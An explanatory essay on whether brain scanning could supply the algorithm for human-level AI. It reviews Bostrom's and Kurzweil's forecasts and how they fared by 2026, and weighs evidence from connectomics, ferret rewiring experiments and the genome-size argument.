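# Could High-Resolution Brain Scanning Supply the Software for Human-Level AI?

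## Background: hardware, software and what a brain scan can show

High-resolution brain scanning images nervous tissue finely enough to show the individual contacts between nerve cells. Neuroscientists use it mostly to study how brains work. Some AI forecasters are interested in it because, if the brain runs an algorithm for intelligence, a good enough scan might let researchers copy that algorithm into a computer. This section explains the terms from computing and neuroscience needed to follow that idea, and distinguishes between different things "scanning the brain" can mean.

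### Why forecasters separate hardware from software

To do a job, a computer needs enough processing power and memory (the hardware) and a program for the job (the software). In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this distinction to machines as intelligent as people, starting with the hardware. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells, each with some 5,000 connections. If each connection carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal about 5 bits, the brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the nerve tissue of the eye. Extending the trend in computer speeds, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

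The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. By 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) mentioned Fugaku and estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match a brain, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". If he was right, a machine with several hundred times the necessary power already existed, but it could not do what a person does because nobody had solved the software problem, which is to find the right program.

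Forecasters use the term "hardware overhang" for a situation in which the computing power for a task exists but the algorithms lag behind. Chess provides a measured example. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a blog post, tested Stockfish 8, a much later chess program, in some 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. The results suggest that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer. If so, offices had the hardware three years before Deep Blue won but lacked the program. The experimenter approximated the 1994 computer by limiting how many positions Stockfish could search, but did not reduce its memory, which may overstate how well the old machine would have played. A follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine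 on new hardware* (2021), attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the gain in playing strength over eight years to better programs and the rest to faster chips.

The line between hardware and software is less clear in present-day AI, because programmers do not write most of the software. They train it by running a system over enormous numbers of examples and adjusting it. As Carlsmith points out, this turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to code directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs to progress: compute (computing resources), algorithmic advances and data. One measure of algorithmic advances, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is how far the computation needed to train a system of a given ability has fallen.

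Even that measure mixes hardware and software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more the more computing power a developer has. These were the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better way of allocating computing power during training. Many forecasts still rely mainly on hardware. According to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, models that project from trends in computing power give central estimates for human-level AI in the 2030s. The remaining software problem is to choose the network design and learning procedure that will use all that computing power, which is a narrower but still recognisable version of the problem as it stood in 1998.

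### Neurons, synapses and their sizes

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. A neuron sends a brief electrical impulse, called a spike, down its axon, a thin fibre that branches towards other neurons. Where a branch meets another neuron, it forms a synapse. An arriving spike can release chemicals there that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Most synapses sit on the receiving cell's dendrites, which branch like a tree. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how neurons and synapses behave, often more slowly and over a wider area. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with experience, and a learning rule describes when and by how much.

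The cerebral cortex is a folded sheet, a few millimetres thick, that covers most of the brain in mammals. Perception, planning and language all depend heavily on it, so most people who hope to find an algorithm for intelligence expect to find it there.

Estimates of some basic quantities still vary widely. Bostrom's calculation assumed about 100 signals a second at each connection, while Carlsmith, two decades later, preferred between 0.1 and 1 spike a second for each neuron. Not all neurons signal in spikes, as the textbook neuron does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), reports that researchers think only a few neurons spike in *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long roundworm widely used in laboratories. The worm's motor neurons seem to pass on smoothly graded signals instead.

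Mapping a brain means working across a huge range of sizes. A human brain is about 15 centimetres long. The body of a neuron measures perhaps 10 to 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in the human cortex, and only 2 to 6 in the fly. A synapse is a few hundred nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, and the thinnest axons are about 100 nanometres thick or less. Such an axon may run for centimetres, and anyone tracing it who loses track of it at one point can't follow the rest. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives about 15 nanometres as the width of one pixel in the images that mappers use. At that scale, a line along the length of a human brain would be about ten million pixels long.

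Neuron counts vary just as widely. The counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, Schons, and *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay on the prospects for copying brains. The mouse and human brain volumes are calculated from Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for the share of each brain that one cubic millimetre represents.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
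| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1.4 million |

The number of neurons rises roughly 500-fold from worm to fly, roughly 500-fold again from fly to mouse, and more than 1,000-fold from mouse to human. All four have more synapses than neurons, and Carlsmith estimates that the human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.

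A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to each other, and through how many synapses. Biologists published the first one in 1986, for the roundworm C. elegans, after assembling it from several animals over about 15 years. They now also have complete connectomes for the fruit fly, but not for any mammal.

### Two measurements that share a name

"Scanning" can mean imaging a brain's anatomy or recording its activity. At the level of single cells these are different procedures, and imaging the anatomy can only be done on a dead animal.

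To make a structural scan, technicians fix the brain chemically so that it keeps its shape, remove it, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, the anatomy of one brain at one moment. The usual instrument, the electron microscope, shows the wiring well but shows little about the molecules, such as the chemical a synapse releases or the receptors on the other side. Those molecules help to set how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires.

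An activity recording measures how neurons fire over time in a living animal. Functional MRI and the other hospital methods that most people think of as brain scans also record living brains, but too coarsely to pick out a single neuron or spike. To do that, experimenters have to insert electrodes, or make neurons glow when active and film them through a microscope. These films typically capture 1 to 30 frames a second, so they miss many spikes, and last from minutes to hours. One large worm data set contains 16 minutes of activity from each animal's head, filmed at 1.7 frames a second.

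The other limit is how much of a nervous system researchers can record at once. According to Schons, the largest share of neurons anyone has recorded simultaneously is about 80 per cent in the larval zebrafish, 50 per cent in the worm, 2 per cent in the mouse, 1 per cent in the fly and practically none in humans. Biologists know the fly's complete wiring, but they have recorded a smaller share of its neurons than of the mouse's, partly because air-filled tubes in the fly's brain scatter light.

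The gap between structural scans and recordings of brain activity will probably widen. Fixed tissue lasts, so a laboratory can spend years imaging it, whereas a living brain moves and tolerates only so much light and surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues regard a connectome of a mammal's brain as hard but not ruled out by physics, and they expect recording every neuron in such a brain to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Schons thinks robust whole-brain recording in mice may not come until late this century, if at all. Forecasters can therefore reasonably count on only structural scans of whole mammalian brains.

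Ideally, both kinds of data would come from the same animal. An experimenter can get both by recording first and slicing the brain afterwards, but very few such data sets exist.

### What a machine does, how it does it, and what it is made of

Whether a perfect structural scan would give a laboratory the brain's software depends on what counts as software. The usual way to think about this comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that fully understanding an information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels. He illustrated the levels with a supermarket cash register.

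The level of explanation that Marr called the computational theory covers what the register computes and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition, so no other operation would do.

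The level of representation and algorithm describes the procedure the register uses to add. This includes a way to write numbers and a set of steps that works on numbers in that form. With ordinary decimal numerals, the usual steps are to add the rightmost digits, carry if the sum exceeds 9, and move left. In binary, where 37 is written as 100101, the steps differ in detail but give the same totals.

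Marr also considers the physical device that carries out the steps. A child doing sums on paper may follow the same steps as the register's wires and transistors. In Marr's other example, two engineers built a computer out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, and it ran a standard tic-tac-toe algorithm that cannot lose.

Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled. Many procedures can perform the same task, and many materials can carry out the same procedure, though some combinations work better than others. Brains have thousands of connections per neuron because their wiring can grow in three dimensions, while a conventional chip has about as many connections as logic gates. Methods that do many things at once are therefore easier to implement in a brain than on a conventional chip.

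A connectome describes the brain's physical structure, whereas the software problem is about the steps the brain carries out. The two are only loosely linked, since the same steps can run on different hardware. This gives some hope of moving an algorithm from brains to chips, but it also means that a complete description of the brain's parts need not make those steps obvious.

### Three things to take from a brain

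A rival shop that wants what the cash register can do has three options. It could duplicate the machine part for part, copy the list of prices stored inside, or learn the rule for carrying digits and program it into a machine it already owns. People who hope to get something useful out of a scanned brain have a similar choice, and they do not always say which option they mean.

The duplicate corresponds to brain emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish from simulation, following a definition that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation also matches them, but does so by running the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary,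 which may imitate the writer's style and opinions well. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain, so if the model is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Sources outside that survey use the terms less consistently. Schons's guide classes large language models as simulations of the brain, while the Asimov Press essay says they are not brain simulators because their architecture is so unlike a brain's. Some models fall in between. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a network of 86 billion simulated neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of real speed. They had to guess which neurons connect to which from an MRI scan of one author's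 brain, and they reduced the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron. Because the wiring was largely invented, the model shows how large a network the hardware can run but very little about the software a brain runs.

The price list corresponds to what one adult has learned, including her memories, her skills and her knowledge of French. Neuroscientists generally suppose that much of this is stored in the strengths of particular synapses, so retrieving it would take a detailed scan of her brain. Most of it would be of limited use to an AI developer.

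The carrying rule corresponds to the general principles by which a brain learns and computes. Algorithm extraction, the goal most relevant to the software problem, means working out these principles so that they can run without a copy of the brain. Bostrom thought this would require two things besides fast hardware and a supply of sights and sounds. One was the brain's learning rules, which he guessed might number as few as two or three. The other was an adequate initial architecture, meaning the layout of the network before experience has shaped it. He wrote in the late 1990s that science was "not very far from knowing what these rules are", but he was more worried about the architecture. If each mental function depended on its own complicated inborn circuitry, accumulated over the whole course of evolution, there would be no short list of principles to extract.

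## The argument from better scans to the right algorithm

Bostrom thought a short list of principles probably did exist. He saw the cortex as fairly uniform and adaptable, and he doubted that evolution had had time to add much specialised circuitry since humans outstripped the other apes. Neuroscientists might therefore learn the brain's main principles long before they understood the whole organ. A few years later the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued more specifically that brain scanners, which improve every year, would reveal the principles on a predictable timetable. Only Kurzweil made scanning central, and the two arguments could be wrong for different reasons.

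### Bostrom's fifteen years

In his 1997 paper, Bostrom compared several ways to solve the software problem. People had spent over a decade typing facts and rules of thumb into CYC, an encyclopedia-like program that drew inferences from them. Bostrom doubted that CYC would convince anyone sceptical of AI. He preferred to give a machine the brain's way of learning, connect it to cameras, microphones and perhaps robot limbs, and let it learn from adults and objects as a child does.

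Bostrom's case for studying the brain depended partly on his low opinion of backpropagation, which engineers already used to train artificial neural networks. This method works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts the connection to reduce it. Bostrom thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, because training time rose steeply with size. A trainer also had to supply an error signal for every output neuron, which he could not see happening outside narrow tasks. He considered Hebbian learning more realistic. Under that rule, a connection grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire. Nobody had shown that this could explain everything people learn, so he expected that the brain also learns from reward, and perhaps in ways still unknown.

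Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that this would take fifteen years, which gave 2012. He meant the time until researchers knew the basic principles well enough to program them, and he expected a complete understanding of the brain to take longer. His main reason was that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, and that better tools were on the way. He listed electrodes that record from many neurons at once, links between neurons and chips, faster computers for simulations, drugs that act on particular receptors, and improved scanners. If scanning had stalled, progress with the other tools might still have been enough. He did not hold firmly to 2012 even within the paper, and suggested in a passage on hardware that neuroscientists might know enough to simulate the cortex efficiently by 2004 to 2008.

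He added four postscripts between 1998 and 2008, mostly about hardware. In 2000 he noted that computers were running ahead of schedule and that progress in software is harder to measure. In 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power. He also described the new Blue Brain project in Switzerland, which aimed to build an accurate software replica of a cortical column, a small block of cortex with about 10,000 neurons, within two to three years. He hoped the project would provide evidence about hardware, in the form of an upper limit on the computing power that human intelligence needs.

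In the same postscript, Bostrom mentioned mapping one person's brain in three dimensions and emulating it, which he called an extreme version of his approach. He was more cautious in the last postscript, from 2008, where he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 per cent and saw no major breakthrough in general AI. He did not discuss the 2012 date again.

### Kurzweil's yearly doubling

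In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that information technologies improve exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. He expected computers to match the brain's processing power soon, but agreed that power was not enough. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about the same year, he said that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He proposed to get the software by studying the human brain, the one working example of human intelligence.

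Kurzweil gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He compared existing brain research to studying an unfamiliar computer with magnetic sensors placed around the case. An observer could tell that one circuit board is busy whenever the machine updates a database, but not how the board stores or transforms information. Engineers who want to copy a competitor's product attach probes to particular points in the circuit and follow the signals. Neuroscientists had no equivalent. Functional MRI could resolve details only down to about one to three millimetres, and each image took a second or more.

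Kurzweil expected this to change quickly. By his figures, the resolution of noninvasive brain scanners per unit volume was doubling about every twelve months, and scanning speed and the amount of data were growing at similar rates. He thought researchers could turn new data on a brain region into a working model with little delay. Once they had modelled every region, AI developers could adopt the brain's methods, improve them, and run them on hardware far faster than neurons.

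For the finest detail, Kurzweil relied on nanobots, hypothetical robots about the size of a blood cell. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and report by radio. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell widths of a capillary, so a nanobot could stay in the bloodstream and observe a neuron's activity by pushing a thin arm, up to about 50 micrometres long, through the tightly packed cells of the vessel wall. Kurzweil's "scanning" therefore combines a structural scan with an activity recording, and he could assume that researchers would have both for the whole human brain.

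Kurzweil sometimes overstated how close the instruments were to what reverse engineering requires. In 2001 he described a plan to scan a mouse at just under 200 nanometres as very near the necessary resolution, but the thinnest axons are half that width or less. Kurzweil (2006) told an audience that the latest scanners could see single connections between neurons without surgery, and gave a technology from the University of Pennsylvania as his example. He apparently meant a camera he had described in the book, where he wrote that it worked only on exposed and stained brain tissue and that its first versions reached a depth of ten micrometres.

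His examples of brain modelling are stronger. The engineer Lloyd Watts had written software that imitated more than a dozen of the brain regions that process sound. It ran in real time, and when used as the first stage of a speech-recognition system, it could pick out one speaker against background noise, which such systems had not managed before. A group at the University of Texas had simulated part of the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and coordinates movement, with over 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. They tested it on a standard learning experiment in which a tone accompanies a puff of air to the eye. After one or two hundred repetitions, a person starts to blink at the tone alone, and stops again if the tone keeps coming without the puff. After the researchers tuned various parameters, the simulation matched the results from people and animals reasonably well. When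 they deleted parts of the simulated network, its performance resembled that of rabbits with similar damage.

These models show that people can extract useful procedures from parts of the brain, but neither came from the kind of scan Kurzweil was forecasting. Watts started at the ear, where the biology was best understood, and worked inwards from studies of particular cell types. The Texas group's computer wired up the cerebellum by general rules, much as genes do, and did not copy the connections of any individual animal. In both cases, the researchers already knew what the circuit was for, such as locating a sound or timing a blink. In Marr's terms, they had the top level of explanation and were looking for the one below. Nobody can say as exactly what the areas of cortex involved in planning or conversation compute.

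Kurzweil also argued that the brain's underlying design should be simple. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that he thought it would compress to between 30 and 100 million. He attributed slightly more than half of that to the brain. He estimated that an adult brain contains about 10¹⁸ bits of information, roughly a billion times as much as the compressed genome. Most of the difference must come from experience and from the repetition of patterns such as the cerebellum's basic wiring, which is encoded once in the genome and repeated billions of times in the tissue.

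This does limit the length of the brain's initial recipe, if we take for granted the living cells that carry it out. But the limit is loose, because tens of millions of bytes leave room for a great many special-purpose designs. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil himself described the brain as several hundred regions, each with its own organisation, types of neuron and pattern of connections. He relied on each region being simpler than its parts, whereas Bostrom hoped for two or three learning rules that would serve the whole cortex.

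### The argument as five premises

Combining the two versions and leaving out the dates gives an argument with five premises:

1. The brain's intelligence rests on a procedure that is far simpler to state than the brain itself.
2. Within decades, scanning will capture enough of a brain at high enough resolution.
3. What the scan captures fixes how the neurons behave.
4. From that information, researchers can either read off the algorithm or run the brain as a copy.
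5. All this happens before another route supplies the software.

Few people need all five at full strength, because it matters what they want from the scan.

Running a copy of a brain doesn't require intelligence to come from a simple procedure. If intelligence turns out to be a thousand unrelated tricks, a faithful copy will contain all of them, and nobody has to know what they are. But the scan has to be much more complete. It has to cover every part of the brain that thinking depends on and provide enough detail to determine how each neuron there will behave, since the copyist has no theory to fill the gaps. The computer also has to be bigger. Kurzweil estimated that matching human abilities region by region would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second and 10¹³ bits of memory. For a copy of a particular person, he allowed a thousand times the computation and 100,000 times the memory.

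Copying a brain appeals largely because it seems to avoid the hard work of understanding one. In 2001 Kurzweil thought a copyist would have to understand only local processes in the brain, but by 2005 he considered it unlikely in practice that anyone could copy a brain without knowing its principles of operation. A copyist has to decide, for example, whether to record only how much of a molecule a synapse contains, or also the molecule's position and shape. Kurzweil saw no way to check such choices without a working theory. He therefore expected machines that simulate human intelligence in general by 2029, and successful copies of individuals only by the end of the 2030s. If he was right about the order, copying a brain would come too late to solve the software problem, because the people able to do it would already have the algorithm.

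Extracting the principles requires less scanning. Kurzweil wrote that researchers would need to see only enough of a region's connections to understand the basic pattern, which they could combine with laboratory studies of each type of neuron. Those studies could use a typical cell of each type, so the scan would not have to show exactly how individual neurons behave. If the areas of the cortex share a design, scanning a small block of cortex, possibly from a mouse, might be enough. Bostrom's version of the argument might not need a large scan.

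The extractor has a harder job after the scan, because there has to be a procedure simple enough to find and somebody has to recognise it in the data. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves later objected to Kurzweil that this kind of understanding does not speed up the way instruments do. Learning rules are particularly difficult to find because a structural scan shows the connections at only one moment. Researchers would have to infer how the connections change by comparing many brains, or observe the changes in living ones. Kurzweil's nanobots would have recorded those changes, but a forecaster who expects only structural scans of whole mammalian brains can't assume that such recordings will exist.

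The argument from scanning also depends on timing. If AI developers find the software elsewhere first, scanning would still teach people a great deal about brains, but the software problem would already be solved. Kurzweil (2007) agreed that researchers could reach human-level AI without ever looking at a brain, and said he offered reverse engineering as "more of an existence proof", a demonstration that human-level AI is possible. He also expected human-level AI to come out of ordinary AI research, as programs with narrow skills gradually became broader. His forecast for AI could therefore be right even if the argument from scanning fails.

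Because the premises form a chain, the conclusion is less likely than any one of them. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent, and the chance for the four that a copyist needs is about 41 per cent. Readers can easily forget this when reading a vivid account of nanobots in capillaries, and *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* names detailed storytelling as one of the book's two persistent faults.

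### The dates and what came of them

Kurzweil gave several dates for much the same achievement. In an interview excerpted by Econlib (2005), he expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He told Computerworld, in an interview about the 2005 book, that accurate simulations of all the regions would exist by the late 2020s. In 2007 he said within twenty years, and in the two pieces for Edge he had said within thirty. He called each of these estimates conservative. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he added that people would largely have mastered the software for intelligence by 2029.

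The table compares the main forecasts with the position in late 2026. Bostrom made the first and Kurzweil the others.

| Made in | Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Enough knowledge of the brain's basic principles to program them | 2012 | Missed |
| 2001 | Complete maps of all relevant neurons and synapses in the human brain | 2021 to 2030 | No complete map of any mammal's brain |
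| about 2001 | A complete map of the brain and a model of how each region works | about 2031 | Not yet due |
| 2005 | Effective models of the whole brain | mid-2020s | Missed |
| 2005 | Nanobots that scan living brains from inside | 2020s | No such device |
| 2005 | Accurate, detailed simulation of all brain regions | late 2020s | Not yet due, but far off |
| 2005 | Successful copies of individual people | end of the 2030s | Not yet due |

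By 2012 neuroscientists had not agreed on the learning rules of the cortex, and they still haven't. Kurzweil's mid-2020s forecast included a full understanding of the brain's methods, which people plainly do not have. The part about "effective" models is debatable, since he did not define the term and researchers do have models of many regions. The forecasts for the late 2020s are still open, but to meet them, biologists would have to go from complete wiring diagrams of a worm and a fly to working models of every region of the human brain in about three years.

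Both men's hardware forecasts from the same period were roughly right. Engineers had been measuring hardware progress for decades, while the quantity both men got wrong depended on discoveries.

Because Bostrom called his date a wild guess, missing it is mostly evidence about the speed of neuroscience and counts little against the argument. The argument depends on whether the brain uses a compact procedure and whether its wiring fixes its activity, and neither depends on the year. Decades of unsuccessful searching should perhaps lower one's confidence in a compact procedure a little, since a simple procedure should be easier to find. But researchers could hardly have found one without adequate data, and Kurzweil himself said that functional MRI was too coarse to reverse engineer anything.

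Kurzweil's missed predictions are more informative because he claimed to derive his dates from a trend. Even if resolution per unit of volume had doubled every year for twenty years, a one-millimetre scanner would have improved only to about ten micrometres, which is the width of a cell body and far too coarse to resolve a synapse. His forecast of scanning synapses in a living human brain by the 2020s therefore depended on nanobots, which required a series of inventions that a trend in scanner resolution could not guarantee. The book's other persistent fault, according to the review, is that Kurzweil picked technologies that fit his law of exponential progress and left out those that didn't.

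His favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project. Critics had calculated that it would take thousands of years at the early rate of sequencing, but it finished on time in 2003. This is a fair reply to the claim that a brain map is impossible because present scanners are slow. It helps less with the step from the map to the algorithm, because the project produced only the sequence, and biologists are still working out what much of it does.

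The delays have most weakened the premise that scanning will succeed before any other route. In 2012, the year of Bostrom's guess, an artificial neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers had trained its 650,000 artificial neurons by backpropagation, a method that Bostrom expected to work for a few thousand. Developers now use the same method to train language models at a vastly larger scale. Bostrom had also worried about who would supply the right answers for training, but developers can use ordinary text, where the right answer is the next word. Backpropagation, an engineering method, now does much of what Bostrom had looked to the brain for.

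This makes Kurzweil's best-known date hard to use as a test of the scanning argument. In *Can We Reverse-Engineer the Brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked him how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, and he answered that he had "consistently said 2029". If machines reach human-level intelligence by that year, he will have been right about the date, but this will be evidence that scanning could have supplied the software only if their designers took the crucial methods from scanned brains.

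## Whether the cortex runs one compact algorithm

People who accept the first premise, that a compact procedure underlies the brain's intelligence, usually start from the cortex's uniform structure. Almost every part of it has the same six layers, with similar kinds of neuron in each, although different parts handle sight, hearing and finger movement. In 1978 the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all the parts share one basic circuit. On his view, visual cortex differs from auditory cortex mainly in its connections to the rest of the body and brain, and anyone who understood one small patch would understand the principle of the whole cortex.

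Bostrom used the same evidence, and quoted an anatomist who had found the similarities between species as well as between areas. But two circuits with the same cells in the same layers can differ in which cells connect to which. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean pointed out in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) that neuroscientists still did not agree, after nearly four decades, on whether a common circuit exists. A more direct test is to connect an area to a different sense organ and see what the area does.

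### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay near the centre of the brain with a separate compartment for each sense. In a newborn ferret, the fibres from the eyes are still growing towards their targets, so a surgeon can redirect them. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. Experimenters damaged a part of the midbrain where many of these fibres normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory compartment of the thalamus. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the vacant compartment. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) confirmed in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that the route from there to the cortex was unchanged. The auditory cortex therefore developed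 while receiving signals from the eyes.

Auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of pitch, from low to high. In rewired ferrets, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found a two-dimensional map of the retina there instead (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*). In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to edges at one angle, and neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles, forming a map with points, called pinwheels, around which all the angles meet. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared four rewired ferrets with three normal ones. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective for angle as cells in normal visual cortex, but their map was less orderly, with about 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex.

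The wiring within the cortex had changed too. Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one spot to label the cells connected to it. They found about 12 patches of labelled cells in both rewired auditory cortex and normal visual cortex, compared with 4 in normal auditory cortex. The patches in the rewired animals were intermediate in size.

None of this shows whether the animals could see with this tissue, or whether light reaching it seemed to them like a sound. To find out, experimenters rewired only one half of the brain, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains. They trained the ferrets to go left for a light shown to the normal half and right for a sound. When they then showed a light to the rewired half, the ferrets went left, as they had learned to do for light. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that the animals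 still responded correctly after the experimenters destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side, but lost most of this ability when the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Through this route, the ferrets could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but could not resolve stripes as fine as the normal visual pathway can.

Makin and Krakauer disagree with the many people who have taken these results to mean that any piece of cortex can learn any job. They point out that the ferrets' behaviour did not show that the animals used the new map of angles. They think the auditory cortex was applying a general operation it already had, such as detecting a signal, to a new input. The original experimenters had similarly suggested that the primary sensory areas all share certain standard operations, whatever the sense.

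This is a serious objection to the idea that cortical areas can change what they compute. It is a much weaker objection to Mountcastle's proposal, which requires only that the areas compute much the same thing to begin with. On either reading, the experiments are good evidence that hearing and vision share at least part of an algorithm.

The rewiring experiments are poor evidence about the rest of the cortex. In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), Marcus and colleagues note that experimenters had rerouted inputs only between primary sensory areas, which are the most likely to resemble each other. The growing fibres also relied partly on chemical cues that the visual and auditory areas share. Marcus and colleagues knew of no published success in sending visual input to the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that people use for planning, and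 Makin and Krakauer still called the likely result an open question in 2023. Even the auditory cortex may normally process some visual input. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons there respond to light in ordinary ferrets, although Sharma and colleagues, using a coarser optical method, detected no visual activity in the primary auditory cortex of two normal animals.

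### Blind readers and early brain damage

Bostrom also cited a 1997 experiment on Braille readers who had lost their sight early. When researchers briefly disrupted the readers' visual cortex with pulses from a magnetic coil, the readers made twice as many errors as when the coil discharged into the air. Apparently they were using visual cortex to read by touch.

Makin and Krakauer are sceptical of this interpretation. Pulses over the visual cortex caused more errors than pulses over the area that receives touch from the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. Later experimenters found that such pulses also interfere with blind people's processing of word meanings, so the errors may have had little to do with touch. The effect of a pulse can also spread to other parts of the brain. Researchers have since found responses to touch and sound in blind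 people's visual cortex, but mostly in its higher areas, which may handle more than one sense in sighted people too.

Bostrom's other human evidence was that children can often compensate for early damage to the cortex because other areas take over. But Makin and Krakauer write that recovery from a stroke around the time of birth is often poor. Language is a partial exception, since some children who lose the usual language areas on the left speak normally using the matching areas on the right. Those areas already take some part in language in people with undamaged brains, so the children seem to be strengthening an existing ability. If any patch of cortex could do any job, we would expect children to recover better and a wider range of areas to take over.

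### What a short genome limits

Kurzweil's genome argument does not depend on how adaptable the cortex is. He repeated it in a talk in August 2010, and the talk started a public quarrel with the biologist PZ Myers. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes a press account of the arithmetic. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because there are four possibilities. The total is six billion bits, which Kurzweil rounds to 800 million bytes. This time he put the compressed size at about 50 million bytes and the brain's share at 25 million, or a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line.

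Identifying a synapse's target among 86 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. A list of the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses, a low estimate for a human brain, would therefore take up about 460 trillion bytes, about 18 million times Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. The genome is far too small to hold such a list, so it can only contain rules for growing the wiring.

Myers objected that the genome contains molecular tools, along with switches that make cells respond to their surroundings, rather than the brain's design. He argued that the brain emerges as billions of cells interact, so a programmer would have to simulate the whole of development to get from the genome to a brain. His example was RHEB, a protein active in the brain, which he reckoned would shrink to about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. RHEB helps control how cells multiply by activating one group of proteins and inhibiting another. Biologists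 had to learn this by experiment because nobody could work it out from the sequence.

Kurzweil replied that he had proposed studying the brain itself, not reconstructing it from the genome. He said he had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain's design, before experience acts on it, cannot be as complicated as some people claim. This answers Myers's first article, which attacks a method that Kurzweil did not recommend. In a second article, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) disputed that the genome limits the brain's complexity in this way. He argued that the size of a seed does not limit the complexity of a process that keeps adding information as it runs. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor does not show how much information an operating system or a computer game contains.

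The comparison is less damaging than Myers thought. People write software and load it onto a machine, so it doesn't grow out of the transistors. The equivalent of software for a child is what she learns, which Kurzweil had excluded. If development adds information to a brain, the main candidates for its source are the surroundings and random molecular events. Developers can give a machine surroundings to learn from. The random events differ from one person to the next, even between identical twins, so they are unlikely to explain human intelligence.

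*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post that sides mostly with Myers, objects that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs light to organise itself, and the language areas need to hear speech. The timing of this input also matters. In *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, Griswold and Van Hooser opened ferrets' eyes too early and found that their visual neurons later responded abnormally to moving patterns. Growing an artificial brain from a short recipe would therefore require knowing a good deal about what to show it and when, which makes the recipe harder to use but does not make it longer.

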